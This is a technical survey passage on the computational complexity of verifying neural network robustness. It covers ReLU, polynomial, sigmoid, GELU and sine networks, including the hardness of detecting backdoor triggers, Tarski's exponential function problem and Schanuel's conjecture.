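Suppose x0 and the weights are rational. Each linear program above with a nonempty region has an optimal solution at a corner, where enough inequalities hold with equality to determine every variable. Solving linear equations with rational coefficients gives rational numbers, so the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii are rational or infinite.

In ℓ2, let z be the nearest point of a region to x0. The inequalities that hold with equality at z, taken as equations, define a flat set, such as a line or a plane, and z is also the nearest point of that set to x0. So z is the foot of the perpendicular from x0 to the set, and it again solves linear equations with rational coefficients. Both z and the squared distance are therefore rational. The distance itself can be irrational, but giving its square specifies the ℓ2 radius exactly.

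### An example with two units

Consider a classifier with two inputs and the margin

g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2).

At x0 = (0, 0) the margin is 2. If both units are off, the margin stays at 2, so the label does not change within this pattern, but it does change somewhere within each of the other three.

| Unit x1 + x2 | Unit x1 − x2 | Margin | Zero or negative where | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
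|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 2 | nowhere | none | none | none |
| on | off | 2 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 2 | 1 | √2 | 2 |
| off | on | 2 − 2x1 + 2x2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 1 | 1/2 | √(1/2) | 1 |
| on | on | 2 − 3x1 + x2 | 3x1 − x2 ≥ 2 | 1/2 | √(2/5) | 2/3 |

With both units on, the coefficients of the margin are −3 and 1, so the formula for linear classifiers gives distances to the line where the margin is zero of 2/(3 + 1) = 1/2 in ℓ∞, 2/√10 = √(2/5) in ℓ2 and 2/3 in ℓ1. The nearest points are (1/2, −1/2), (3/5, −1/5) and (2/3, 0). All three belong to the pattern because they satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. If one of them had fallen outside, the nearest point on the line within the pattern would have been farther away.

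The radius is the smallest entry in each column, which is 1/2 in ℓ∞, √(2/5) ≈ 0.632 in ℓ2 and 2/3 in ℓ1. The margin becomes negative just beyond each of the nearest points, so the strict and tie-inclusive radii agree.

Sometimes a single activation pattern is enough to compute the radius. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) compares the distance from x0 to the edge of its linear region with the distance to the decision boundary computed from that region's linear function. If the decision boundary is at least as close as the edge, the distance to the boundary is the exact radius. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a lower bound. In the example, both units are on at x0 = (1/2, 0) and the margin is 1/2. The ℓ2 distance is about 0.354 to the edge and 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.158 to the decision boundary, so the radius is about 0.158. At (0, 0), the test gives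 only the trivial bound 0, because that point lies on the edge of all four regions.

### The cost of trying every pattern

A network with 100 ReLU units has 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30. Many may be empty, especially if the network has few inputs. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, maximized the output of networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units over a box. The maximum always occurs at a point where three planes meet. Each plane is either a face of the box or a plane on which a unit switches on or off. There are 38 such planes and 8,436 ways to choose three, compared with 2^32 patterns, or about 4.3 billion. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs.

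Sälzer and Lange note that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs the network has. Without such a bound, finding a violation is NP-complete, so there is almost certainly no method that is fast on every network.

The activation pattern at the counterexample and the rival class form a short proof of a violation, which one linear program can check. Guy Katz and colleagues, who stated in 2017 that the reachability problem REACH is NP-complete, used the counterexample itself as the proof. Sälzer and Lange point out that without a bound on the number of digits in the counterexample, writing it down could take exponential time. Using the activation pattern avoids this problem. It also supplies the missing bound, because the linear program for the right pattern has a solution of polynomial length, and that solution is a counterexample.

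### Encoding a logic puzzle as a network

To show that finding violations is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, Sälzer and Lange translate 3-SAT into REACH. An instance of 3-SAT is a formula with true-or-false variables, made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes the whole formula true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, small pieces of network, called gadgets, imitate the logic:

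- not(x) = 1 − x.
- or(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
- and is the sum of the clause values, which equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true.
- bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1.

For example, the clause "not X0, or X1, or not X2" becomes or(1 − x0, x1, 1 − x2). The bool gadget is necessary because a network accepts any real input, including values such as 0.4 that are neither true nor false.

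The 2017 proof had an error in this gadget. It used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, and the output was supposed to lie between 0 and ε only if x was within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange observe that the output is 0 at x = 2ε. The output actually lies between 0 and ε for every x from 0 to 1, so the gadget excludes no value in that range. Their replacement, which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2, works.

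They also merge the gadgets into a single hidden layer. With a small shift, their network turns 3-SAT into a question about a radius. Take a formula with n variables whose clauses each contain three different variables, and let the margin be

g(x) = (n − 1)/2 − Σ_i |x_i − 1/2| + Σ_C ReLU(1 − s_C(x)).

Here s_C(x) is the sum of the values of the three literals in clause C, where a variable has value x_i and a negated variable has value 1 − x_i. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units. Let x0 be the point with every coordinate equal to 1/2. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around x0 is the cube of points with all coordinates between 0 and 1, whose corners are the possible assignments.

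If some assignment makes the formula true, then at its corner the absolute values add up to n/2 and every s_C is at least 1. The margin there is −1/2, so the radius is less than 1/2.

If no assignment makes the formula true, the margin is at least 1/2 everywhere in the cube. For any point x in the cube, some clause C is false at the corner nearest to x. If δ_i is the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to n/2 − Σδ_i. Since C is false at the corner, each of its literals has the value δ_i of its variable at x, so s_C is the sum of three different δ_i and is at most Σδ_i. The margin is therefore at least −1/2 + Σδ_i + 1 − s_C, which is at least 1/2, so the radius is greater than 1/2.

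An algorithm that decides whether the radius exceeds 1/2 could thus solve 3-SAT. For the single clause "X1 or X2 or X3", the margin is −1/2 at the corner (1, 0, 0), which makes the clause true, and 1/2 at (0, 0, 0), which makes it false. The margin is clearly negative in the first case and clearly positive in the second, so the hardness does not depend on ties.

Certifying robustness is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete. Wurm's 2024 paper proves this for ℓ∞ and notes that its proof of membership in coNP fails for ℓ2, because the constraints are no longer linear. Robustness queries in ℓ2 are still in coNP. For a given pattern, the nearest counterexample in ℓ2 solves a system of linear equations, so it is a rational point of polynomial length. That point is a short proof of the violation, which can be checked by running the network on it and comparing its squared distance from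 x0 with ε². Ties need some extra care, as before.

They are also as hard as in ℓ∞. A layer added in front of the network can clip each coordinate to the interval from x0_i − ε to x0_i + ε, using two ReLU units per coordinate. A large enough ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, and clipping maps the ℓ2 ball onto the ℓ∞ ball. So the new network is robust on the ℓ2 ball exactly when the original is robust on the ℓ∞ ball. Wurm's 2024 paper uses extra layers in a similar way to transfer hardness between norms.

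### From yes-or-no answers to the exact radius

Computing the exact radius requires little more than deciding robustness queries. A solvable linear program always has a solution of polynomial length. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) use this standard result in their account of the NP-completeness proof in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. This result implies that the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ radius is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are at most 2^B, where B is polynomial in the length of the network's description and can be computed in advance.

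The algorithm first tests whether the radius exceeds 2^B. If it does, the radius is infinite. Otherwise, the algorithm bisects the interval from 0 to 2^B until it is shorter than 1/2^(2B), which takes about 3B queries. Only one candidate fraction fits in an interval that short, and a standard method based on continued fractions finds it without trying every candidate.

In the two-unit example, suppose we know that the ℓ1 radius is at most 1 and has a denominator of at most 10. Seven queries narrow the radius to the interval from 85/128 to 86/128, and the only such fraction in that interval is 2/3. For ℓ2, the same search works on the squared radius.

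If robustness queries took polynomial time, computing the exact radius would too. Practical solvers can avoid checking most of the 2^N patterns by ruling out many at once, but each query can still take exponential time in the worst case.

### Sontag's theorem and backdoors

In 1985, Eduardo Sontag proved a theorem that determines how much harder verification can become when a property alternates between "there exists" and "for every". The theorem states that deciding statements of linear real arithmetic that begin with k alternating blocks of quantifiers, such as "there exist … for every …" for k = 2, is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes arranged in levels. Level 1 consists of NP, for statements that begin with "there exists", and coNP, for those that begin with "for every". At level 2, the class for statements that begin with "there exists"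 is Σ2, which contains the problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it could also get instant answers to NP questions.

Wurm's 2026 paper applies the theorem to networks. The formula for a network contains a variable for every unit, but the input determines the values of these variables, so only the quantifiers in the property itself count toward the alternation. Some properties that look quite different from robustness are equally hard to check. For example, it is coNP-complete to check that raising one input never lowers an output, or that the output does not depend on a secret part of the input.

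Detecting a backdoor is harder, and is Σ2-complete when the trigger's values come from a finite set. A trigger might be a small patch of pixels that makes the network choose a target class whatever the rest of the image contains.

Wurm's proof uses a ReLU network M that counts the true clauses of a formula at every corner of the cube, and whose output at any other point is at most the count at the corner obtained by rounding. The formula's variables are split into two groups, u and v. Deciding whether some choice of u makes the formula false for every choice of v is Σ2-complete. The trigger sets the inputs for u to 0 or 1, and the rest of the input represents v. The score of class 1 is M, and the score of class 2 is the constant m − 1/2, where m is the number of clauses. A trigger then forces class 2 on every input exactly when, for its choice of u, no choice of v makes all m clauses true.

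Therefore, no method can always detect backdoors by making polynomially many robustness queries unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a low level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. Wurm compares this with existing detectors such as Neural Cleanse, which search heuristically for candidate triggers and test each one. Under the same assumption, no complete detector can replace that search with polynomially many verification queries.

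The proof relies on restricting triggers to finitely many values. If a trigger could use any real number, it could set the input for a variable to 1/2, and M would treat both the variable and its negation as false. For example, the clause "u or not u or u" is true for both truth values of u, so neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger, but u = 1/2 makes M equal 0 and forces class 2. The problem with real-valued triggers is still in Σ2, but whether it is equally hard is an open question.

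Reversing the order of the quantifiers gives the problem of deciding whether a network is robust nowhere, meaning that for every input some small change alters the label. Wurm places this problem on level 2 and says it is harder than certifying robustness at one input. The paper proves only that the problem is no higher than level 2, which does not establish that it is harder.

### Restrictions that do not help

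The problem remains hard even for simple networks. The margin built from 3-SAT above uses only one hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange also prove that REACH stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is 0, c or −d, for any fixed positive rationals c and d. In these constructions, the number of inputs grows with the size of the formula.

Limiting the number of inputs does not help either if the network can be deep. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove that verification is NP-complete for feedforward ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer. A single real number can store a long string of bits as its digits, and a deep network can process them one per step, imitating a Turing machine. The encoding uses only the digits 1 and 3 in base 4, which leaves a gap between numbers with different leading digits, so a continuous function can tell them apart.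 Most points in the input region do not encode any string, so a counterexample there would be meaningless. The network therefore uses its fourth coordinate to record whether it has met an invalid digit, and the output condition excludes those cases. The deep network is built by repeating one small network a limited number of times and unrolling the repetitions into layers.

Limiting the depth and the number of inputs together makes computing the exact radius tractable, as the count of intersecting planes suggests. For one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, the number of combinations of active and inactive units grows only polynomially with the number of units.

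### Randomly perturbed weights

The constructions above use precisely chosen weights, whereas trained weights depend a good deal on chance. Similarly, the simplex method can take exponential time on carefully designed linear programs but is fast in practice. Smoothed analysis explains this by showing that adding a little random noise to any linear program makes the average running time polynomial. Soltanalian proves that noise would not make exact verification easy too.

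In Soltanalian's model, an adversary chooses a network, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise. The results are rounded and limited to the range from −2 to 2. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network, then a randomized algorithm could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most complexity theorists think that is impossible. The implication already holds when the noise has a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, and the network has one hidden layer in which each unit has at most three inputs.

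The proof needs a construction that tolerates noise. Soltanalian uses four ReLU units per clause and shows that the largest output over the cube is exactly (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. A theorem by Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The largest output is m/3 for the first kind of formula and at most 3m/10 for the second, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a gap of at least m/60 on each side.

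The total effect of the noise in the weights also grows in proportion to m. Soltanalian bounds how much each weight can change the output and adds up the bounds. At the chosen noise level, the expected total is less than 0.01m, while the gap is about 0.017m. The probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). With an ordinary 3-SAT reduction, the gap could be a constant such as 1/2, and the bound on the total noise would exceed it in a large network.

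The theorem concerns networks that an adversary designed and that were then perturbed with noise, so it does not show that trained networks are typically hard to verify. It does rule out the explanation that hard cases depend on exact coincidences among the weights.

### Approximating the radius quickly

Some NP-hard optimization problems have fast algorithms that guarantee an answer within, say, a factor of two of the best one. For the robustness radius, an algorithm that returns a lower bound r on the true radius r0 has approximation ratio r0/r. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for the ℓ1 radius of networks with n units, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2. The proof reduces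 from set cover, the problem of covering a set with as few of the given subsets as possible, which is known to be hard to approximate.

The 3-SAT margin gives a much stronger result if we put a clipping layer in front of it that replaces each input coordinate below 0 with 0 and each one above 1 with 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the margin is now at least 1/2 at every input, not just in the cube, so the radius is infinite. If the formula is satisfiable, the ℓ∞ radius is still less than 1/2. An algorithm that approximates the radius within any finite ratio would have to tell these cases apart, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do so unless P = NP. The same argument works in ℓ1 and ℓ2, where the radius in the satisfiable case is at most n/2 and √n/2 respectively, and n is now the number of variables.

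Approximating the radius remains hard even when the radius must be finite. Subtracting ReLU(x1 − 2^n) from the margin ensures that the label eventually changes, but in the unsatisfiable case it changes only at a distance of about 2^n. It is therefore NP-hard to approximate the radius even within an exponentially large factor such as 2^(n/2).

These results concern the worst case. On small trained networks that an exact solver could handle, Weng and colleagues computed lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the true radius, more than 10,000 times faster than the solver. A fast method can be accurate on many networks, but it cannot guarantee an approximation ratio for all of them unless P = NP.

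## Smooth activation functions: polynomials, sigmoids and Tarski's open problem

The exact method for ReLU networks splits the network into finitely many linear pieces. A network with smooth activation functions cannot be split this way, so checking its robustness requires more than linear inequalities. Polynomial units add only multiplication, and the radius is still computable. Sigmoid units add the exponential function, and whether an algorithm exists then depends on a question Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s, which is still open.

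### Polynomial units

A network that can square numbers can also multiply them, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. With enough layers of squaring units, it can compute any polynomial with rational coefficients. A robustness query is then a formula made of polynomial equations and inequalities, with quantifiers over the real numbers. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement of this kind is true.

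Tarski's method is quantifier elimination, which replaces a formula containing "there exists" or "for every" with an equivalent formula that contains neither. For example, "there exists x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. If a statement has no free variables, eliminating its quantifiers leaves only comparisons between specific numbers, which one can check by arithmetic.

The same method finds the radius when applied to the formula "there exists x within distance ε of x0 with g(x) ≤ 0", with ε as a free variable. Eliminating x leaves finitely many polynomial inequalities in ε, joined by "and" and "or". The combined condition holds exactly when ε is at least the tie-inclusive radius, so a finite radius must be a root of one of the polynomials. If x0 and the weights are rational, a finite radius is therefore an algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with rational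 coefficients. Using g(x) < 0 instead gives the strict radius, and the method works equally well in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

For example, suppose a classifier has one input x and margin 1 + x − x⁵, and we want the radius at x0 = 0. The margin is positive for every negative x, and for positive x it reaches zero once, at about 1.167, so the radius is the only real root of x⁵ − x − 1. No formula built from arithmetic and roots expresses this number, but the polynomial specifies it exactly, and one can compute as many digits as needed.

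Tarski's theorem also covers piecewise polynomial units, division and square roots; for example, y = √z can be written as "y² = z and y ≥ 0". It therefore applies to layers that rescale their inputs to a fixed variance.

### The cost of polynomial verification

Searching for a counterexample means asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This problem is the existential theory of the reals, and ∃R is the class of problems that can be translated into it in polynomial time. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) survey the class in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*. It contains NP, since a true-or-false variable can be written as a real number that equals 0 or 1. John Canny proved that it lies within PSPACE. Nobody has shown that ∃R differs from NP, but most researchers expect it to, because a solution may have no short description.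 For example, if a variable equals 2 and each of ten further variables is the square of the one before, the last has 309 digits, and each additional squaring roughly doubles the number of digits.

Because numbers can grow this fast, even finding the label of x0 may be hard. Schaefer and colleagues discuss the problem of deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 1, ends in a positive number. The best known upper bound on its complexity is well above NP. A deep network of squaring units can perform any such sequence of operations, so finding the sign of the network's margin at a single input is at least as hard.

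Schaefer and colleagues also list a 2023 result by Wurm that reachability is ∃R-hard for many common nonlinear activation functions. For squaring units, a short construction shows that robustness queries are this hard too. It starts from a problem that Mikkel Abrahamsen, Anna Adamaszek and Tillmann Miltzow proved ∃R-complete. The variables range from 1/2 to 2, every constraint has the form x_a + x_b = x_c or x_a·x_b = 1, and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies all the constraints. Let the margin be

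g(x) = Σ (x_a + x_b − x_c)² + Σ (x_a·x_b − 1)²,

with one term for each constraint, and let every coordinate of x0 be 5/4. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 3/4 around x0 is exactly the permitted range of the variables. The margin is positive at x0, is never negative, and is zero exactly at the solutions. The tie-inclusive radius is therefore at most 3/4 exactly when the constraints have a solution. Finding such a tie is ∃R-complete, and certifying that there is none is complete for the complementary class, ∀R.

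The hardness doesn't depend on ties. If the constraints have no solution, the margin in the ball is at least 1/2^(2^m), where m can be computed in advance and grows only polynomially with the number of constraints. A chain of m + 1 squaring units that starts from 1/2 produces an even smaller positive number. Subtracting this number makes the margin negative at every solution, but leaves it positive throughout the ball if there are no solutions.

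### Uncertain weights

Products of unknowns also appear in networks without nonlinear units if the weights can vary. Bit flips in memory, radiation and imprecise analog hardware can change a stored weight, so one may want to know whether some change within a given tolerance leads to an unsafe output. Wurm's 2026 paper proves that this question is ∃R-complete even if every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged (the identity activation).

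With fixed weights, such a network computes a linear function plus a constant, and Wurm's 2024 paper shows that it can be verified in polynomial time. If w and x are both unknown, a term w·x makes the query nonlinear.

The proof uses the same kind of constraints as above. The network has one input, fixed at 1. For each variable, an edge leads from the input to a unit v_i, whose value equals the edge's weight, and that weight can take any value in the variable's range. The output condition can include constraints such as v_a + v_b = v_c directly. To express v_a·v_b = 1, the network uses one extra weight q on two edges. The one from the input produces q, and the one from v_a produces q·v_a. The output condition then requires q = v_b and q·v_a = 1.

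Suppose the constraints are v_a + v_a = v_b and v_a·v_b = 1, and the tolerances allow v_a to range from 0.70 to 0.72 and v_b from 1.41 to 1.42. The only solution is v_a = 1/√2 and v_b = √2, so the network reaches the forbidden output at exactly one setting of its weights. That setting is irrational, so testing rational weights would never find it.

Wurm shows that the problem remains ∃R-complete even when the widths of the tolerance intervals shrink as any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. The proof requires two edges that share a weight, as edges in convolutional layers do, and the complexity without weight sharing is an open question. For ReLU networks, certifying that one output stays positive for all permitted weights is ∀R-complete.

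Many complete verifiers translate a ReLU network into linear constraints with binary variables. Wurm points out that no polynomial-size translation of this kind can handle uncertain weights unless ∃R = NP.

### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

A sigmoid unit with weighted sum z outputs the y that satisfies y(1 + e^z) = e^z. For tanh, the equation is y(e^(2z) + 1) = e^(2z) − 1. Adding one such equation for each unit turns a robustness query into a statement about the real exponential field, which is the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the function exp. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) uses this translation to study systems that neural networks control. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about this field, a question now known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

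The radius of a sigmoid network can be transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. For example, a network with one input and the margin 3/4 − σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function, has radius ln 3 (about 1.099) at x0 = 0, because the margin reaches zero at x = ln 3. An exact description of this radius has to involve exp, as in "the r for which e^r = 3".

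The exponential function does not always make verification harder. A final softmax layer never changes the label, so one can drop it, and a ReLU network with a softmax output is therefore as easy to verify as one without it. Softmax layers inside a network, such as those in the attention layers of transformers, have to stay.

As Bollig describes, a two-class classifier often ends in a single sigmoid unit and picks a class by whether that unit's output exceeds a threshold γ. If s is the unit's weighted sum, σ(s) > γ is equivalent to s > ln(γ/(1 − γ)), which is s > 0 when γ = 1/2. For any other rational γ between 0 and 1, the logarithm is irrational. If all the earlier units are ReLU units with rational weights, the smallest and largest values of s on a rational ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball are rational. They therefore can't equal the logarithm, so computing it to enough digits always settles the query.

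### Building exponential arithmetic from a network

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove that Tarski's problem is equivalent to verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units, where NLReLU is a less common activation function defined as ln(1 + ReLU(z)). An algorithm that decides every statement about the real exponential field could verify these networks through the translation above. The converse, that an algorithm for verifying these networks would solve Tarski's problem, is harder to prove.

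Isac and colleagues begin by expressing the natural logarithm. If x is at least 1, then ln x = NLReLU(x − 1). If x is between 0 and 1, they use three functions:

- σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)
- 2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x)

Subtracting the second from the first and adding the third leaves ln x. At x = 1/2, for example, this gives 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln(1/2). The network has no units that compute the inverse functions, but a verification query can constrain an input a to satisfy σ(a) = x, which makes a equal to σ⁻¹(x).

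A query can use logarithms to define exponentials and products. The equation y = e^x means the same as ln y = x. If a and b are positive, their product is the number c for which ln a + ln b = ln c, and separate cases cover zero and negative numbers. A query can therefore express any equation built from polynomials and exponentials.

The remaining difficulty is that a verification query uses only "there exists", while a statement in Tarski's problem can alternate between "there exists" and "for every". Alex Wilkie proved that every formula about the real exponential field is equivalent to one that uses only "there exists". Isac and colleagues knew of no general method for finding the equivalent formula, so they used the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) instead of exp. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to find the equivalent formulas for this function, and that deciding statements about it is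 enough to solve Tarski's problem. Bollig's proof avoids converting formulas by allowing quantifiers in the specification.

### What the equivalence implies for robustness

The proof by Isac and colleagues relies on NLReLU, and they list removing this reliance as future work. The proof also allows any combination of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, whereas a local robustness query involves only a ball of inputs and a condition on the margin.

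NLReLU turns out to be unnecessary. Let t be the number with tanh(t) = 1/2. If a = tanh(s), the addition formula for tanh gives

tanh(s + t) = (a + 1/2)/(1 + a/2) = 2 − 3/(2 + a).

Linear conditions on tanh units can therefore express 1/u for any u = 2 + a between 1 and 3. Rescaling u, or choosing a different value for tanh(t), covers any other range of positive numbers that stays away from 0. Reciprocals then give squares, because for v between −1/2 and 1/2

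v² = 1 − 2/(1/(1 − v) + 1/(1 + v)),

and squares give products. Sigmoid units can replace the tanh units, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, and they also provide exponentials, since e^r = σ(r)/(1 − σ(r)). These products only work for numbers of limited size, but one can write any real number as a fraction p/q with p and q as small as needed. The exponent in exp(1/(1 + x²)) always lies between 0 and 1. An algorithm that could verify networks of sigmoid units alone against arbitrary combinations of linear conditions would thus already solve Tarski's problem.

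Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) connect training to the same theory in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*. They prove that for networks with sigmoid and identity units, deciding whether some choice of weights brings the training error below a threshold is equivalent to deciding the "there exists" statements about the real exponential field. They do not need NLReLU because the weights are unknown, so multiplication is directly available.

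The restriction to a ball and a margin is harder to overcome. To combine many equations into one margin, we can use the function

ψ(z) = σ(1) − σ(−1) − σ(z + 1) + σ(z − 1),

which is zero at z = 0 and positive everywhere else. If each equation has the form z = 0, a second layer of sigmoid units can compute ψ(z) for every equation, and the sum is zero exactly when all the equations hold. Together with the formula for reciprocals, this turns the ∃R-complete problem from before into a tie-inclusive robustness query for a sigmoid network. Exact robustness queries for sigmoid networks are therefore at least as hard as those for polynomial ones.

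This doesn't make them as hard as Tarski's problem. The fractions p/q require q to be nonzero, and a tie in a closed ball cannot express that condition directly. So even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer, the equivalence that Isac and colleagues proved leaves open whether local robustness of ordinary sigmoid networks is decidable.

### Schanuel's conjecture

For a sigmoid network, as for any network with continuous scores, a systematic search eventually finds a point with a negative margin if the ball contains one. If the margin is positive throughout a closed ball, dividing the ball into ever smaller boxes and bounding the margin on each will eventually confirm it. Neither method halts if the smallest margin in the ball is exactly zero.

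Hankala and colleagues find the same distinction in logic. If a "there exists" statement uses only strict inequalities, its truth is semi-decidable for exp and for many other continuous functions. Tarski's problem is equivalent to whether this still holds for exp when the statement can also contain equations.

Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, limits the algebraic relations that can hold among numbers and their exponentials. Let x1, …, xn be linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only if every multiple is zero. The conjecture states that some n of the 2n numbers x1, …, xn, e^x1, …, e^xn are algebraically independent, meaning that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes at those n numbers.

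With n = 1 and x1 = 1, the conjecture reduces to the statement that e is transcendental, which Charles Hermite proved in 1873. A case with n = 2 arises when one sigmoid unit feeds another. The numbers 1 and σ(1) = e/(1 + e) are linearly independent because e is irrational. The conjecture then implies that e and e^σ(1) are algebraically independent, so the output σ(σ(1)) cannot equal 2/3, any other rational number, or any fraction built from e by arithmetic.

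Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the theory of the real exponential field is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers. They gave an algorithm that tests whether a polynomial in x1, …, xn and e^x1, …, e^xn has a real zero, and showed that this test is enough to decide the theory.

Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field*, give a new proof that leads to a simpler algorithm. They consider the following axioms:

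- The numbers form an ordered field.
- Every nonempty set that a formula can define, and that has an upper bound, has a least upper bound.
- The function exp is its own derivative, and exp(0) = 1.

Assuming Schanuel's conjecture, they show that every statement about the real exponential field can be proved or disproved from these axioms. An algorithm can therefore decide any such statement by listing proofs from the axioms until it finds a proof of the statement or of its negation.

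The axioms are true of the real numbers, so any answer from this search is correct even if Schanuel's conjecture is false. The conjecture only guarantees that the search halts. The search is therefore a sound verifier for sigmoid networks, and it is also complete if the conjecture is true. However, it is far too slow to use, and the theorem gives no bound on its running time.

As Berarducci and Gallinaro note, Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that the theory's decidability is equivalent to a weak form of Schanuel's conjecture. A proof that the theory is undecidable would therefore refute the full conjecture. In *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026), D'Aquino and Eterović still assumed the full conjecture to prove a theorem about the common zeros of two exponential polynomials.

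### Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer

Ivanov and colleagues prove, without relying on a conjecture, a decidability result for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and inputs in a box. The inputs appear only inside exponents, so a change of variables can remove the exponentials. For example, if the weights are 1/2 and 1/3, setting v1 = e^(x1/6) and v2 = e^(x2/6) gives e^(x1/2 + x2/3) = v1³·v2². Each hidden unit then becomes a polynomial equation in v1, v2 and its own output, so Tarski's theorem applies.

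Their theorem requires e^b to be rational for each bias b, with a similar condition on the limits of the box. This rules out every rational bias except 0, because e^b is irrational for all the others. But the method also works for any rational biases and limits. Each e^b and the exponentials of the limits are then integer powers of a single number, τ = e^(1/M), for some whole number M. If we treat τ as a free variable t and eliminate the other variables, the query becomes a combination of polynomial inequalities in t. Since τ is transcendental, none of these polynomials can be zero at t = τ unless it is zero everywhere. Calculating τ to enough digits therefore gives the sign of each polynomial and answers the query.

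Robustness in ℓ∞ is thus decidable for every sigmoid network with one hidden layer and rational weights. It is also decidable in ℓ1, because a linear inequality in the inputs becomes an inequality between products of powers of the new variables. This method doesn't work for the ℓ2 ball, because x1² becomes the square of a logarithm. It also doesn't work for networks with two hidden layers, because the outputs of the first layer appear inside the exponents of the second.

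### GELU

The GELU activation, common in transformers, is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is less than z. Computing Φ requires the error function, an integral of e^(−t²) that cannot be written as a finite formula in exponentials, logarithms and algebraic operations. The translation used for the sigmoid therefore does not work for GELU, and Schanuel's conjecture does not determine when an expression containing the error function is exactly zero. Finding strict violations is still semi-decidable, because the theorem by Hankala and colleagues covers any function whose values an algorithm can bound ever more tightly on small intervals.

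Many programs replace GELU with an approximation, such as z·σ(1.702z) or a formula with tanh. With rational constants, these approximations can be defined in the real exponential field, so networks that use them are verifiable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. But replacing the exact function changes the classifier slightly and can change its robustness radius.

### Sine

Some networks use sine units to represent images and other signals. Sine has infinitely many evenly spaced zeros, so a formula can use it to define the integers. The number π is the only p between 3 and 4 with sin(p) = 0, and x is an integer exactly when sin(πx) = 0. Formulas of real arithmetic with sine can therefore express that a polynomial equation has an integer solution, and by Matiyasevich's theorem no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

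The radius is uncomputable for networks with both sine and squaring units. Given a polynomial P with integer coefficients, such a network can compute a margin equal to the sum of P(x)², the square of sin(p·x_i) for each variable, and further squares that force p to equal π. The margin is never negative, and it is zero somewhere exactly when P has an integer solution. Because no algorithm can decide whether P has an integer solution, none can decide whether the tie-inclusive radius is finite. Hankala and colleagues use the undecidability of real arithmetic with sine to show that training networks with sine units is undecidable. In training, the products come from the unknown weights, which can be arbitrarily large.

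The same argument cannot work for sigmoid networks. Berarducci and Gallinaro explain that every set of real numbers definable in the real exponential field is a finite union of points and intervals. The set of integers is not such a union, so no formula in the language of the real exponential field can define it.

The argument also does not apply to sine networks on a bounded ball. The weights and the ball bound the weighted sum of each first-layer unit. If all the hidden units are sine units, later layers receive inputs between −1 and 1, so their sums are bounded too. Each unit therefore uses sine only on an interval from −B to B, for some B computable in advance, and this interval contains only finitely many multiples of π. The double-angle formulas reduce sine on this interval to sine and cosine of arguments between −1 and 1.

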